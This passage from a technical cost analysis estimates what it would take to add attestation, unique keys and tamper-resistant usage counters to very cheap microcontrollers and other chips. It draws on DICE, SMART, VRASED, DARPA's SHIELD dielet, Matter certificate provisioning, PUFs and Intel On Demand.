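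Write-once program memory helps keep the price down. *The cheapest flash microcontroller you can buy is actually an Arm Cortex-M0+* (Carlson, 2023) reports that all the parts selling for as little as 4 cents have it, and that rewritable flash starts at about 10 cents. Neither the PMS150C nor the CH32V003 has a cryptographic engine or a way to hide a key from the rest of the program.

### Why additions hurt more on a tiny chip

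The 10,000-gate block from the first worked example takes up 0.133 mm² at 180 nm, or 30 per cent of the PMS150C's estimated die. It would take up only 3 to 5 per cent of the CH32V003's die, because that chip has smaller gates and a larger die. The block would shrink to about 0.02 mm² on the newer 65 nm process that Texas Instruments already uses for its low-cost MSPM0 microcontrollers.

Memory is a bigger problem than logic. A chip with spare program memory, such as the STM32U5, can run its cryptography in software at almost no cost, but the PMS150C has no program memory to spare. Its working memory is also too small. SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte blocks, and a single block would fill all of it before the calculation began. A signature from a 256-bit elliptic curve is also 64 bytes long. Any software approach would therefore need more program memory and more working memory.

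STMicroelectronics' code for P-256 signatures, including hashing and fixed data, takes 16 to 18 kilobytes, enough to fill or exceed the flash memory of even the CH32V003. Smaller versions exist, but they are slower, and the CH32V003 has no multiply instruction to speed them up.

Pins are scarce too. A six-pin PMS150C has four left after power and ground, and a two-wire connection for attestation would use half of them. Each extra pin needs a pad and protection circuits, which at 180 nm take up about 0.01 mm², as much area as 750 gates. An extra pin might also force the maker to use a larger package. Many products that use these chips, such as night lights and toys, have no data connection, so someone would have to hold a reader against each one to attest it.

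### An identity from one secret and a hash

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) needs the least special hardware of any attestation standard. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes it for designers who have no access to a TPM. At every start-up, fixed code hashes the first program that the chip will run and combines the result with a secret unique to the device:

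identity = HMAC(secret, hash(first program))

HMAC is a hash that also takes a key, so only someone with the secret can calculate the result. The fixed code then locks the secret until the next reset, erases any copies and passes the identity to the program. If even one bit of the program changes, it receives a different identity. To attest, the chip answers the verifier's challenge using either this identity as a key or a signing key derived from it.

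The hardware consists of storage for the secret, read-only memory for the fixed code, and a lock that software can close but only a reset can open. The specification gives no gate count, but the lock might need about 100 gates. The code adds more to the chip than the hardware does. Microsoft recommends keeping the lowest layer of code simple and leaving key management to later layers. With public-key certificates, the layers together can reach about 160 kilobytes, ten times the CH32V003's flash.

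Start-up time depends mainly on the cryptography. *An Efficient Secure Boot Mechanism Leveraging DICE as a Use Case* (Budak, Safieh and colleagues, 2026) tested the LPC55S69, a 96 MHz microcontroller, with a 50-kilobyte application. The first time the chip runs a new program, it checks the manufacturer's RSA signature. It then calculates its own check value for the program, using a key derived from the DICE secret, and stores it. At later starts, the chip recalculates the value and compares it with the stored one.

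| 2,048-bit RSA, 50 KB application | Hash in software | Hash engine |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checked at every start | 183 ms | 108 ms |
| First start with the new method | 184 ms | 113 ms |
| Later starts with the new method | 89 ms | 15 ms |

Avoiding the signature saves about 93 milliseconds, and the hash engine saves about 74.

The start-up delay can be negligible on larger chips. In *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT*, Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues (2026) added DICE to the start-up code of a RISC-V system with cryptographic accelerators, and start-up took less than 1 per cent longer. Even without DICE, that system took far longer to start than a simple microcontroller does, so the percentage would not apply to a three-cent chip.

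### Attestation at any time

DICE measures a program only when the chip starts, while SMART, a research design from 2012, can measure it whenever a verifier asks. SMART adds a small block of read-only memory that holds the attestation code and a key that only this code can read. A few comparators check the address of each instruction and reset the chip if a program enters the attestation code anywhere but its first instruction or leaves it anywhere but its last.

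In *SMART* (2012), El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues added this to open-source copies of two common microcontroller cores, the 8-bit AVR and the 16-bit MSP430. They synthesised both on a 180 nm process, in which a gate takes up 9.37 square micrometres, close to the 10 assumed in earlier estimates.

| Part, in gate equivalents | AVR | MSP430 |
|---|---|---|
| Original chip, with memory | 103,000 | 128,000 |
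| Added to the core | 300 | 700 |
| Added read-only memory | 10,300 | 12,700 |
| Increase in area | 10% | 10% |

At least 95 per cent of the added area is memory for the code, so counting only the few hundred gates of access rules would understate SMART's added area by a factor of roughly 20 to 35. The paper is inconsistent on some details. Its text gives 1,000 added gates for the AVR core, and says the code needs 4 kilobytes on the AVR and 6 on the MSP430, while its table of areas swaps the two memory sizes. The areas listed in the table fit the sizes in the text better, since the MSP430's memory takes up more area than the AVR's.

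The original chips had 32 kilobytes of flash and several kilobytes of working memory, so the 10 per cent increase doesn't apply to a chip like the PMS150C. SMART adds 0.10 to 0.13 mm² of silicon, which costs 0.19 to 0.24 cents.

*VRASED* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) follows a similar plan, but includes a mathematical proof that the hardware and software enforce the intended rules. It is built around an MSP430 core on an Artix-7 FPGA. The standard version adds 122 lookup tables (6.6 per cent) and 37 registers (5.4 per cent), which might correspond to about 1,000 gates on an ordinary chip.

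The standard version also reserves 2.3 kilobytes of working memory for the attestation code. At the memory density that El Defrawy and colleagues report, this would occupy about 0.14 mm² at 180 nm, more than the code does. Another version uses ordinary working memory and erases it afterwards. It needs only 22 more bytes of code and takes almost exactly as long, though the chip must also clear its memory at every reset. That version is the better choice for a very cheap chip.

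| Design | Test platform | Added logic | Code | Reserved working memory | Time at 8 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | AVR and MSP430, 180 nm synthesis | 300–1,000 gates | 4–6 KB | none | 287 ms for 1 KB |
| VRASED, standard | MSP430 on an FPGA | 122 lookup tables, 37 registers | 4.5 KB | 2.3 KB | 450 ms for 4 KB |
| VRASED, erasing | MSP430 on an FPGA | 112 lookup tables, 33 registers | 4.5 KB | none | 452 ms for 4 KB |

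De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also compared VRASED with SANCUS, which does everything in hardware. SANCUS added 12 times as many lookup tables and 22 times as many registers as VRASED, and attested 4 kilobytes in 1.3 million clock cycles, compared with VRASED's 3.6 million. At 8 MHz, SANCUS would save about 0.3 seconds per attestation, which hardly matters if the chip attests once a day.

Power figures for these designs are less useful. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) reports that a related extension, PAIR, raised an MSP430 core's static power from 71 to 76 milliwatts. Those figures are for an FPGA, which powers a lot of circuitry that an ordinary chip would not contain. The PMS150C draws about 500 nanoamps when powered down, or less than 2 microwatts, according to Carlson's 2019 table.

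### The smallest cryptographic engines

A dedicated engine can replace the software. The gate counts below are for compact versions without masking, and the areas and costs use the earlier figures for a 180 nm process.

| Engine | Gates | Area | Silicon cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, one bit at a time | about 1,560 | 0.021 mm² | 0.04 cents |
| AES, eight bits at a time | about 2,400 | 0.032 mm² | 0.06 cents |
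| Ascon | about 2,600 | 0.035 mm² | 0.07 cents |
| SHA-256 | roughly 10,000 | 0.13 mm² | 0.25 cents |
| Elliptic-curve arithmetic | 9,000 or more | 0.12 mm² | 0.23 cents |

The smallest AES engine is slow because it processes one bit per clock cycle. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles each 16-byte block in ten rounds, and *The Area-Latency Symbiosis* (Balli, Caforio and Banik, 2021) gives 168 cycles per round for the bit-by-bit approach, or about 1,700 cycles per block. The 2,400-gate engine needs only 226 cycles per block, which makes it more than seven times as fast for an extra 0.02 cents. The smallest version therefore makes sense only on chips with almost no gates to spare.

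Ascon is a newer family of algorithms designed for small devices. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, published it as a standard in August 2025. Its main advantage is that a single engine can encrypt, authenticate and hash. A chip that uses AES for authentication and SHA-256 for hashing needs about 12,000 gates for the two engines, while one Ascon engine could do both jobs with less than a quarter of that.

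The smallest Ascon circuits take thousands of cycles per block, and designers can trade area for speed over a wide range. Khan, Inayat and colleagues found that a version with separate circuitry for every round took up 7.6 times as much area as one that reuses a single round's circuitry.

Hardware for elliptic-curve signatures, including a hash engine, needs about 19,000 gates, 12 times as many as the smallest AES engine. That total includes the 9,000-gate elliptic-curve circuit behind Petrie's off-switch, and engines for today's usual 256-bit curves tend to be larger. Software can do the arithmetic instead, but it is slow on a small core. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues cite a figure of about 9 million cycles for the MSP430 to do one operation on a common curve, which is more than a second at 8 MHz.

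### Who holds the keys

AES, Ascon and HMAC need little computation because the chip and the verifier share a secret. But anyone who can check an answer can also produce one, which isn't true of public-key signatures. So a party that everyone trusts has to hold the keys, and every verifier has to go through that party.

Storing the keys would be easy. The 32-byte keys and 8-byte identity numbers of a billion chips would take up 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. But the key holder would have to answer queries for as long as the chips remained in use, and each country or company would have to trust its answers. A regulator supervising domestic manufacturers could plausibly run such a service, but two states that distrust each other would have more trouble agreeing on who should run it.

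DICE partly solves this problem by letting a verifier check a device without learning its underlying secret. The party that knows the secret calculates the identity the device will have when running one approved program, and gives the verifier only that identity. The verifier needs a new one after every firmware update. It can also use the identity to produce the device's answers for that program itself, so others would still have to trust it.

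The method that Budak and colleagues tested avoids the problem because the chip both calculates and checks the stored value, so nobody else needs the key. The method works for deciding whether to run a program but not for proving to an outsider which program is running.

### DARPA's grain-of-sand chip

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to make an authentication chip cheap enough to put inside almost any other chip's package. Its SHIELD programme aimed to keep counterfeit parts out of military equipment, according to DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense*. DARPA wanted the chip, called a "dielet", to measure 0.1 mm on a side and contain encryption, sensors and a radio. It was to have up to 100,000 transistors, or about 25,000 gates, use less than 50 microwatts, and cost a fraction of a cent.

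Two teams worked on it. Northrop Grumman's design, described in *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small “Dielets”*, was 20 micrometres thick and used a 14 nm process. The research institute SRI International used TSMC's 28 nm process. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) shows SRI's finished dielet and its installation in the package of a Xilinx FPGA.

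SRI's dielet contains an AES engine and a 256-bit key, which the factory writes while the chips are still on the wafer. Kane, Braun and colleagues explain in *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD)* that the dielet has its antennas on the chip, unlike an ordinary radio tag. A handheld reader powers the dielet by radio and passes it a challenge from a server that holds a copy of every key. The exchange takes 1 to 2 seconds, including the internet delay.

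The dielet seems to have met its cost target, though only by estimate. In AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, Leef, who then managed the programme, put the cost at less than one cent, compared with 25 cents or more for existing security devices. He said the teams had demonstrated a prototype and were looking for partners to adopt it. Neither a sale price nor the programme's total budget seems to be public, and the cost per dielet presumably excludes that budget.

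The silicon could cost less than a cent. Suppose a 28 nm wafer costs $3,000 and the saw cuts lanes 50 micrometres wide. Each dielet then uses 0.0225 mm² of wafer, and the saw destroys more than half of that. One wafer yields about 2.7 million dielets at 0.11 cents each. If writing and recording each key takes a tenth of a second, it would cost 0.28 cents at the tester rate used earlier, two and a half times as much as the silicon.

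Installation could cost even more. Bernstein and colleagues present a supply model in which chipmakers send their products to a SHIELD facility, which adds the dielets and ships the products back or onward. That might be practical for an FPGA costing hundreds of dollars but not for a three-cent microcontroller. The same presentation suggests building the circuit into unused space on the host chip instead, which would avoid shipping the chip to the facility and placing a dielet.

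The dielet also does less than governance silicon would have to. It has no electrical connection to its host, so it can identify the package but cannot measure the host's software or count the host's work.

### Radio tags with and without cryptography

Radio tags, which sell in the billions, show how small an identity chip can be. A plain tag chip needs only a number and a radio. North Carolina State University announced one measuring 125 by 245 micrometres, made at 55 nm, that works with the standard readers used in warehouses and shops. Its area is about 0.03 mm², three times that of the SHIELD dielet, and it needs an external antenna.

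Adding a 2,400-gate AES engine would increase this chip's area by roughly 0.004 mm², or about 14 per cent, and its cost by around 0.02 cents. Market prices for tags with and without AES differ by much more. In very large orders, a plain warehouse label costs roughly 3 to 10 cents. In orders of a few thousand, plain tags that phones can read cost perhaps 10 to 15 cents, and similar tags with AES about 30 to 60 cents. These prices are approximate because sellers quote most large orders privately.

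If those prices are about right, cryptography adds at least 15 cents to a tag, hundreds of times the cost of the engine's silicon. Some of the difference pays for more memory, handling keys and running the service that checks the tags. Smaller sales volumes and the seller's margin probably account for much of the rest, as with the microcontrollers that cost 15 cents more for engines already on the die.

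Public-key tags are possible but much larger. One experimental tag with elliptic-curve cryptography and its own antennas is made in a 65 nm process and measures 1.6 mm², about 160 times the area of the dielet and more than three times the estimated area of a PMS150C.

### Attestation on a three-cent chip

The smallest practical attestation block for a chip like the PMS150C would probably use AES and a shared key. A reader sends a 16-byte random number through two of the chip's pins. The block encrypts that number, mixes the result with the first 16 bytes of the program, and encrypts again, repeating this for each 16 bytes until the program ends. It sends back the final 16 bytes. The key holder then repeats the calculation on an approved copy of the program and checks whether the answers match.

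This needs the 2,400-gate AES engine and perhaps 1,500 gates to read the program memory, protect the key and handle the two pins. A further 0.005 mm² is a generous allowance for storing the key and an identity number in one-time-programmable memory:

area = 3,900 × 10 ÷ 0.75 + 5,000 = 57,000 square micrometres, or 0.057 mm²

The block costs 0.11 cents at 1.9 cents per square millimetre. The table compares it with two alternatives. The SMART-style version has 1,000 gates of access rules, 4 kilobytes of read-only memory and 256 bytes of extra working memory. The public-key version has elliptic-curve and SHA-256 engines and the same 1,500 gates of control logic.

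| Version | Added area | Increase in die area | Silicon cost | Share of a 3-cent price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES engine, shared key | 0.057 mm² | 13% | 0.11 cents | 4% |
| SMART-style software, shared key | 0.13 mm² | 29% | 0.25 cents | 8% |
| Elliptic-curve engine | 0.28 mm² | 62% | 0.53 cents | 18% |

Hardware is cheaper than software here because the memory for the code would take up more space than the AES engine. Software would probably be cheaper on the CH32V003, since the existing flash could hold the 4 kilobytes of attestation code, though this would leave a quarter less space for the customer's program. The AES engine is much faster, and would process a 1-kilobyte program in about 2 milliseconds at 8 MHz, compared with 287 milliseconds for SMART.

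The die area is the least certain input. If the PMS150C's die were 1 mm² instead of 0.45 mm², the AES block would add only 6 per cent to its area, though the block would cost the same in cents. If masking, which protects the key better, tripled the size of the AES engine, the block would add 27 per cent to the 0.45 mm² die and its cost would rise to 0.23 cents.

Buyers might pay more than these amounts, because the chip sells for nearly three times the cost of its silicon. If Padauk and its distributors kept that ratio, the price would rise by about 10 per cent for the AES version, 24 per cent for the software version and 50 per cent for the elliptic-curve version.

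The AES block would use little standby power. If the chip's standby current of 500 nanoamps grew in proportion to its area, the block would add about 65 nanoamps. Over a year, that would use 0.6 milliamp-hours, or a quarter of a per cent of a typical coin cell's capacity.

The design work is modest, but its cost matters for chips this cheap. One developer moved SMART from the AVR to the MSP430 in a week, and each version changed fewer than 200 lines of the core's hardware description. A commercial version would need far more testing. If it took two person-years at $300,000 each, the $600,000 would add 0.06 cents per chip over a billion chips. Over 100 million chips, it would add 0.6 cents each, more than five times the cost of the AES block's silicon.

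## Writing keys and usage counters into each chip

A factory uses the same masks for every chip on a wafer, so adding a circuit to all of them costs little more than the area it takes up. But masks can't give each chip its own private key, or a usage counter that keeps its value when the power is off.

The smart-home industry already puts individual keys into cheap devices. Matter, a standard for products such as lights, locks and sensors, requires every unit to have a device attestation certificate, a signed statement that links the device's public key to its maker and model. A home hub checks the certificate before letting the device join the network and, according to SSL.com's *Matter DAC*, rejects any device without a valid one.

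### From key generation to revocation

Giving a Matter device its identity takes five steps, and a governance scheme would need much the same ones.

1. Generate a key pair. Either the chip does this itself or the factory uses a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that creates and stores keys.
2. Put the private key in protected memory. A key from an HSM has to reach the chip through the test equipment. A key generated on the chip stays there, and the chip sends out only a request for a certificate, signed with the new key. Silicon Labs' *Matter Device Attestation* describes this second method as the ideal.
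3. Sign the certificate. An intermediate authority signs it, and a top-level authority has to certify the intermediate one. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry group behind Matter, approves the top-level authorities.
4. Store the certificate in the device and keep a record of it. Sample software for Matter from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps the issuing logs for five years.
5. Revoke the certificate if the key leaks. Since version 1.3, Matter has required intermediate authorities to support revocation lists and publish them in a shared ledger, according to DigiCert, which also issues Matter certificates.

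### What the steps cost

At the earlier rate of $100 an hour, a tester costs 2.8 cents a second. Creating a key pair for a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about as much calculation as one signature. An STM32U575 computes a signature in software in 11 to 17 milliseconds, which is less than 0.05 cents of tester time. A simple 8 MHz microcontroller would need over a second, or 3 cents, which is as much as the cheapest chips sell for. Testing 64 chips at once would reduce this to 0.05 cents each.

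Waiting for the certificate can cost more than generating the key. If the tester had to wait half a second for a reply from a distant server, the wait would cost 1.4 cents. A factory can avoid the delay by keeping an intermediate certificate authority on site, or by collecting the public keys at one stage of production and writing the certificates at a later one.

The private key and a 64-bit identity number need 320 bits of memory, which would cost about 0.02 cents in write-once memory at 180 nm. The device's certificate is much longer, up to 600 bytes under Matter, and the device also carries the intermediate authority's certificate, which can be the same length. Together they could fill 7 per cent of the CH32V003's flash and would not fit in the PMS150C. Neither certificate is secret, so a chip that always attests to an online verifier could leave them on a server and store only its key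 and number. A Matter device has to store both certificates because the hub requests them from the device.

Companies that issue Matter certificates mostly quote prices privately, but AWS publishes its prices for running a certificate authority on its servers. It charges $400 a month for the authority. The first 1,000 certificates in a month cost 75 cents each, the next 9,000 35 cents each, and any beyond that a tenth of a cent each.

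| Certificates issued in one month | Total charge | Charge per certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $4,300 | 43 cents |
| 100,000 | $4,390 | 4.4 cents |
| 1 million | $5,290 | 0.53 cents |
| 100 million | $104,290 | 0.10 cents |

The monthly tiers make certificates cheaper for manufacturers that issue them in large batches. A million certificates spread evenly over a year would cost 5.2 cents each, ten times as much as a million in one month. A factory that injects keys can generate a year's supply in advance and have the certificates signed together. If the chips generate their own keys, the authority can't sign their certificates until the chips exist.

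Alibaba Cloud's *PCA certificate billing* lists a similar price scale, which starts at 70 cents per certificate and drops to zero after the first 120,000 in a calendar year. Even if every certificate from the 1,001st to the 120,000th cost 30 cents, the year's bill would be $36,400, or 0.04 cents per chip for 100 million chips. The chipmaker's volume therefore affects the certificate cost per chip far more than its choice of supplier does. AWS (2025) raised the number of certificates that one authority can issue from 1 million to 100 million, so a billion chips would need ten authorities.

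Revocation can be the most expensive step if the scheme uses an online service to check whether each certificate is still valid. AWS charges 6 cents for each certificate checked during a month, plus a tiny fee per query. For a chip that attests at least once a month for ten years, the monthly charges come to $7.20, more than the price of most microcontrollers. A revocation list is much cheaper because the verifier downloads it once and uses it for every chip. If a scheme had revoked one million of a billion certificates, the list would take up about 40 megabytes, at about 40 bytes per entry.

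The authority has to keep running to update the revocation list, which would cost $48,000 over ten years at $400 a month. Some schemes, such as Azure Sphere, avoid revocation by using certificates that soon expire. AWS charges 5.8 cents for a certificate that lasts up to a week, so weekly renewal at list price would cost about $3 per chip per year. A large licensing body would do better to run its own servers, since signing certificates takes very little computing power.

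The cost of the secure site is the least certain. The SSL Store, which resells DigiCert's service, lists the expenses of a manufacturer that runs its own Matter authority, including hardware, software, staff, security and outside audits, but gives no total. The table is based on the assumptions that the site costs $500,000 a year, that creating, writing and checking each key takes a tenth of a second of tester time, with one chip tested at a time, and that the authority issues each year's certificates in a single month.

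| Cost per chip | 1 million chips a year | 100 million chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tester time | 0.28 cents | 0.28 cents |
| Memory for the key and identity number, 180 nm | 0.02 cents | 0.02 cents |
| Certificate | 0.53 cents | 0.10 cents |
| Secure site | 50 cents | 0.50 cents |
| Authority kept open for ten years | 4.8 cents | 0.05 cents |
| Total | about 56 cents | about 1 cent |

Storing the records hardly affects the total, but the staff to maintain a registry would cost much more. At $2 million a year for 15 years, they would add 3 cents per chip if the registry covered a billion chips in total, or 0.2 cents if it added a billion chips every year.

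### What chipmakers charge for provisioning

Small manufacturers usually pay someone else to provision their chips. Microchip sells the same secure elements with and without keys, so the price difference is roughly what it charges for provisioning.

| Secure element | Without keys | With keys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATECC608C | $0.54 | $0.80 | $0.26 |
| ATECC608B, the previous generation | $0.66 | $1.06 | $0.40 |

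The prices are for orders of one or two thousand chips. The newer chip's prices come from Microchip's *ATECC608C* and Findchips' *ATECC608C-TFLXTLSU*, and the older chip's come from Octopart's *Microchip ATECC608B-SSHDA-T* and *Microchip ATECC608B-TFLXTLSU*. The price differences are approximate because the listings date from different times and the two older-chip listings cover different packages.

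The charge depends on how much the customer wants to change. Microchip's *ATECC608C Trust Platform Variants and Provisioning Services* lists three levels: chips with preset settings and keys, chips with standard settings and the customer's own credentials, and fully customised chips. Chips are also cheaper in bulk. One older chip, with keys for a long-range radio network, costs $1.58 each in packs of ten, $1.26 in hundreds and $1.02 in lots of 2,000, according to Microchip's *ATECC608B-TNGACT*.

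Doing the work in-house can cost even more. Ravichandran's *Cost Optimization through Automated Programming and Security Provisioning* estimates that a device maker spends $0.50 to $5.00 per unit on key injection and setting up secure start-up, and another $0.50 to $2.00 on loading firmware. Programming equipment can cost up to $100,000. These estimates may be high, since Ravichandran wrote the paper for Silicon Labs to promote its provisioning service. They also describe small production runs, because the paper's "high volume" category starts at 50,000 units. The 56-cent estimate for a million chips is near the bottom of the range for key injection, and a chipmaker producing 100 million should pay far less per chip.

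Espressif, which makes Wi-Fi chips and modules, offers Matter provisioning at three stages. It can program the modules in its own factory, supply a tool that fetches certificates while the customer's production line is running, or send certificates over the internet to products that people have already bought. A governance scheme could use this last method to add identities to chips already in use, if those chips had protected memory for a key. This would avoid the tester time but not the cost of the certificates or the registry.

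### Three sources of the secret

A factory can inject a secret into the chip from a hardware security module (HSM), or the chip can generate one with its own random number generator. The chip can also derive a secret from tiny differences between its transistors, using a circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF).

Discrete TPMs often carry injected keys. The original TPM specification required each chip to generate its own endorsement key, but later versions allowed manufacturers to generate it elsewhere. Svenda and colleagues explain that this was because RSA keys take so long to create. A discrete TPM takes seconds on average but occasionally minutes, and a factory that processes chips in batches has to wait for the slowest one. A batch of 64 chips averaging 4.5 seconds each, like the fastest discrete TPM in Microsoft's 2015 tests, would typically take about 15 seconds. That time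 would add 0.7 cents to the cost of each chip, while generating elliptic-curve keys would add almost nothing.

Svenda and colleagues looked for injected keys by comparing the first byte of each endorsement key with the first bytes of keys that the same kind of TPM had generated itself. An endorsement key whose first byte never appeared in the TPM's own keys must have been generated elsewhere. They found injected keys in TPMs from Infineon and Nuvoton. The 225 endorsement keys from one Infineon version matched the pattern of keys from a particular Utimaco HSM. STMicroelectronics' certification documents also describe generating the keys in an HSM, but the seven keys available from its TPMs were too few to confirm this. Firmware TPMs and those running on Pluton showed no sign of injected keys.

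A PUF doesn't need to store a secret. The most common kind uses ordinary working memory. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and small manufacturing differences make most cells settle the same way every time. The pattern differs from chip to chip, so each chip can turn its own pattern into a key. But some cells change from one start to the next, so the chip also needs an error-correcting circuit and some stored "helper data" to recover exactly the same key.

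The helper data can take up far more memory than the key it replaces. The PUF in the LPC55S69, the microcontroller used in the DICE start-up tests, needs 1,192 bytes of helper data, 37 times the size of a 256-bit key. The data doesn't have to be secret, so a chip with ordinary flash can store it there cheaply. In write-once memory at 180 nm, it could take up 0.24 mm², more than half of the PMS150C's estimated die area.

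| At 180 nm | Injected key | Key generated on the chip | PUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added parts | 256 bits of memory | 256 bits and a random number generator | 1 KB of working memory and 5,000–10,000 gates |
| Area | 0.006 mm² | 0.02 mm² | 0.12–0.19 mm², plus helper data |
| Silicon cost | 0.01 cents | 0.04 cents | 0.2–0.4 cents, plus helper data |
| Time on the tester | about 10 ms | about 15 ms to over 1 s | tens of ms, plus any public-key calculation |
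| When failures appear | mostly in the factory | mostly in the factory | sometimes years later |

These are rough estimates for typical designs, and they leave out the signature engine that any chip with a public key would need. A chip with a kilobyte of working memory could save 0.054 mm² by using that memory for the PUF at start-up and for ordinary programs afterwards. The PMS150C has only 64 bytes, too few to do this.

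The factory can check an injected or generated key immediately and discard the chip if the key is wrong. Discarding one chip in a thousand would add less than 0.1 cents to the cost of an 80-cent microcontroller. Finding the same faults only after the chips are assembled into $5 modules would add 0.5 cents to the cost of each module. A PUF can pass the factory test and later produce the wrong key, especially in extreme temperatures or as the chip ages. If a billion chips each started once a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures a day. Restarting the chip would fix most of them, but manufacturers would still have to handle complaints.

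A PUF also saves little work in the factory, because someone still has to read out each chip's public key and sign a certificate for it. Petrie mentions PUFs as an option for the off-switch block that stores shared secret bits, but works out only the antifuse version because it is simpler. For the cheapest chips, which would share a secret key with a verifier, injection is probably the best choice, because the verifier needs a copy of the key anyway and the chip doesn't need a random number generator.

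### Memory that survives a power cut

A key needs to be written only once, in the factory, where the tester can supply the high voltage that antifuses require. A usage counter has to change throughout the chip's life, so the chip needs memory that it can write by itself, and a small circuit to raise the voltage if that memory uses antifuses.

Fuses and antifuses usually need no extra manufacturing steps, but each bit can record only one count. Petrie's five years of daily licences need about 1,800 bits. Over the same period, hourly counts would need about 44,000 bits and a count every minute about 2.6 million. The next table gives the silicon cost at 40 nm, using the higher price of 5 cents per square millimetre. It assumes 10 square micrometres for each fuse, 1 for each antifuse and 0.15 for each bit of flash, including control circuits, plus 0.02 mm² for the antifuses' voltage circuit.

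| Where the chip saves the count | Daily for 5 years | Hourly for 5 years | Every minute for 5 years | Energy per count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses | 0.1 cents | 2.2 cents | $1.31 | about 0.4 µJ |
| Antifuses | 0.1 cents | 0.3 cents | 13 cents | about 0.1 µJ |
| Flash, if the chip already has it | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents | about 1 µJ |
| Separate secure element | about 50 cents | about 50 cents | about 50 cents | up to 1,000 µJ |

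Flash is a cheap place to store counts that change often because the chip can erase and reuse it. Flash typically wears out after about 10,000 erasures, so a sensible design spreads the writes. For example, a chip could save each count as a new 16-byte entry and alternate between two 8-kilobyte pages, erasing one whenever the other fills up. The two pages hold 1,024 entries, so they can record about 10 million counts before wearing out, or one every minute for 19 years. This scheme would fill the CH32V003's entire flash, so a chip that small would need smaller pages or less frequent saves.

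Keys and usage counters cost the most to add to chips without rewritable memory, because adding flash raises the price of the whole wafer. The RP2350, for example, has a 5.3 mm² die with no flash. If flash raised the wafer price by 20 per cent, as assumed earlier, each die would cost 2 to 5 cents more. A phone processor made on an advanced process would usually have to use write-once memory or a separate chip.

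Saving the count less often can avoid that expense. The RP2350 already has 8 kilobytes of write-once memory. Five years of daily counts would use 3 per cent of it, and hourly counts would use about two thirds. To ensure that all work is counted, the chip could deduct each hour from its allowance before the hour begins. The owner would then lose an average of half an hour of allowance each time the device was switched off. That would hardly matter for a server, but it would soon use up the allowance of a device used for a few minutes at a time.

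Saving a usage count uses significant energy only if a separate chip does it. A sensor that draws an average of 2 microamps at 3 volts uses about 0.5 joules a day. Saving a count to flash every minute would add 0.0014 joules a day. If a separate secure element saved each count instead, running for 25 milliseconds at its signing current, it would use about 1 millijoule per count, or 1.5 joules a day, and cut the battery's life by roughly three quarters.

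### Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand, Intel's most ambitious attempt at licensing hardware features, let customers pay to switch on accelerators already on the die of certain Xeon server processors. Software wrote a signed licence into the processor's non-volatile memory. The processor checked the signature with a key stored earlier, then activated the feature at the next full restart. The processor could also produce a signed report of how much the customer had used the licensed features, which is close to what a governance meter would do.

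The added memory cost was probably negligible, because a customer might buy only a few licences during the processor's life. Intel could also sell several versions of a processor without making a different die for each, as STMicroelectronics probably does with the U575 and U585.

Intel seems to have ended the programme anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the programme's public software in November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the feature was in the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon but is missing from Xeon 6. Intel doesn't appear to have published the licence prices.

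The main problem seems to have been weak demand. Large cloud companies saw little sense in paying again to use silicon they had already bought, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel Kills Pay-to-Use "Software Defined Silicon" Initiative*. TechRadar compares the programme with an earlier Intel scheme. In 2010, Intel charged about $50 for a code that activated extra cache and Hyper-Threading on a single desktop processor, but soon withdrew the offer after a hostile reaction. A legal requirement would not depend on customers choosing to pay, but buyers might resent it for the same reason.

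### Counters in cartridges and medical disposables

One-way counters have done better commercially in disposable products. A printer can check that an ink cartridge is genuine by sending a challenge to the cartridge's chip. As the printer uses ink, it advances a counter on the chip that can never go back, so a refilled cartridge still counts as empty. Medical equipment can use the same method to stop a hospital from using a disposable probe too many times.

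Microchip sells the ATECC608C for this purpose as well as for network devices. The chip has two one-way counters, each of which can count to about 2.1 million, enough for one count every minute for four years. One version has three metal contacts that touch the printer or instrument directly, so the cartridge doesn't need a circuit board. That version costs 59 cents on a reel in quantities of 5,000 or more, compared with 49 cents for the cheapest ordinary version.

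Analog Devices' DS28E38, another authentication chip for consumables, combines a PUF with a 17-bit counter that only counts down. It allows up to 131,071 uses, which would last about 15 years at one use an hour.

Like a TPM, neither chip measures anything itself. The printer controls when the counter advances, and the manufacturer can rely on the printer because it also made the printer. A licensing scheme could not rely on ordinary software on the main processor in the same way.

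A 59-cent chip is also easier to justify in a $30 cartridge than beside an 80-cent microcontroller. It is about 2 per cent of the cartridge's price, and it protects the manufacturer's income from later cartridge sales.

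## Estimated additions for four kinds of chip

The products and designs described so far differ in size, manufacturing process and sales volume. To compare them, this estimate applies their figures to four reference chips and two levels of added hardware. At the attestation level, a chip has its own key and can sign a statement about its software. At the licensing level, it also checks licences, counts its use, stops when the allowance runs out, and uses masking, duplicated logic and sensors to resist physical attack.

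| Input | Data-centre accelerator | Phone or laptop processor | One-dollar microcontroller | Five-cent microcontroller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled on | Nvidia H100 | Apple A19 Pro | Raspberry Pi RP2350A | PMS150C and CH32V003 |
| Price | $20,000 (guess) | $60 (guess) | $1 | 5 cents |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 100 mm² | 5 mm² | 1 mm² (guess) |
| Process node | 5 nm class | 3 nm | 40 nm | 180 nm |
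| Silicon cost per mm² | 42 cents | 35 cents | 3 cents | 1.9 cents |
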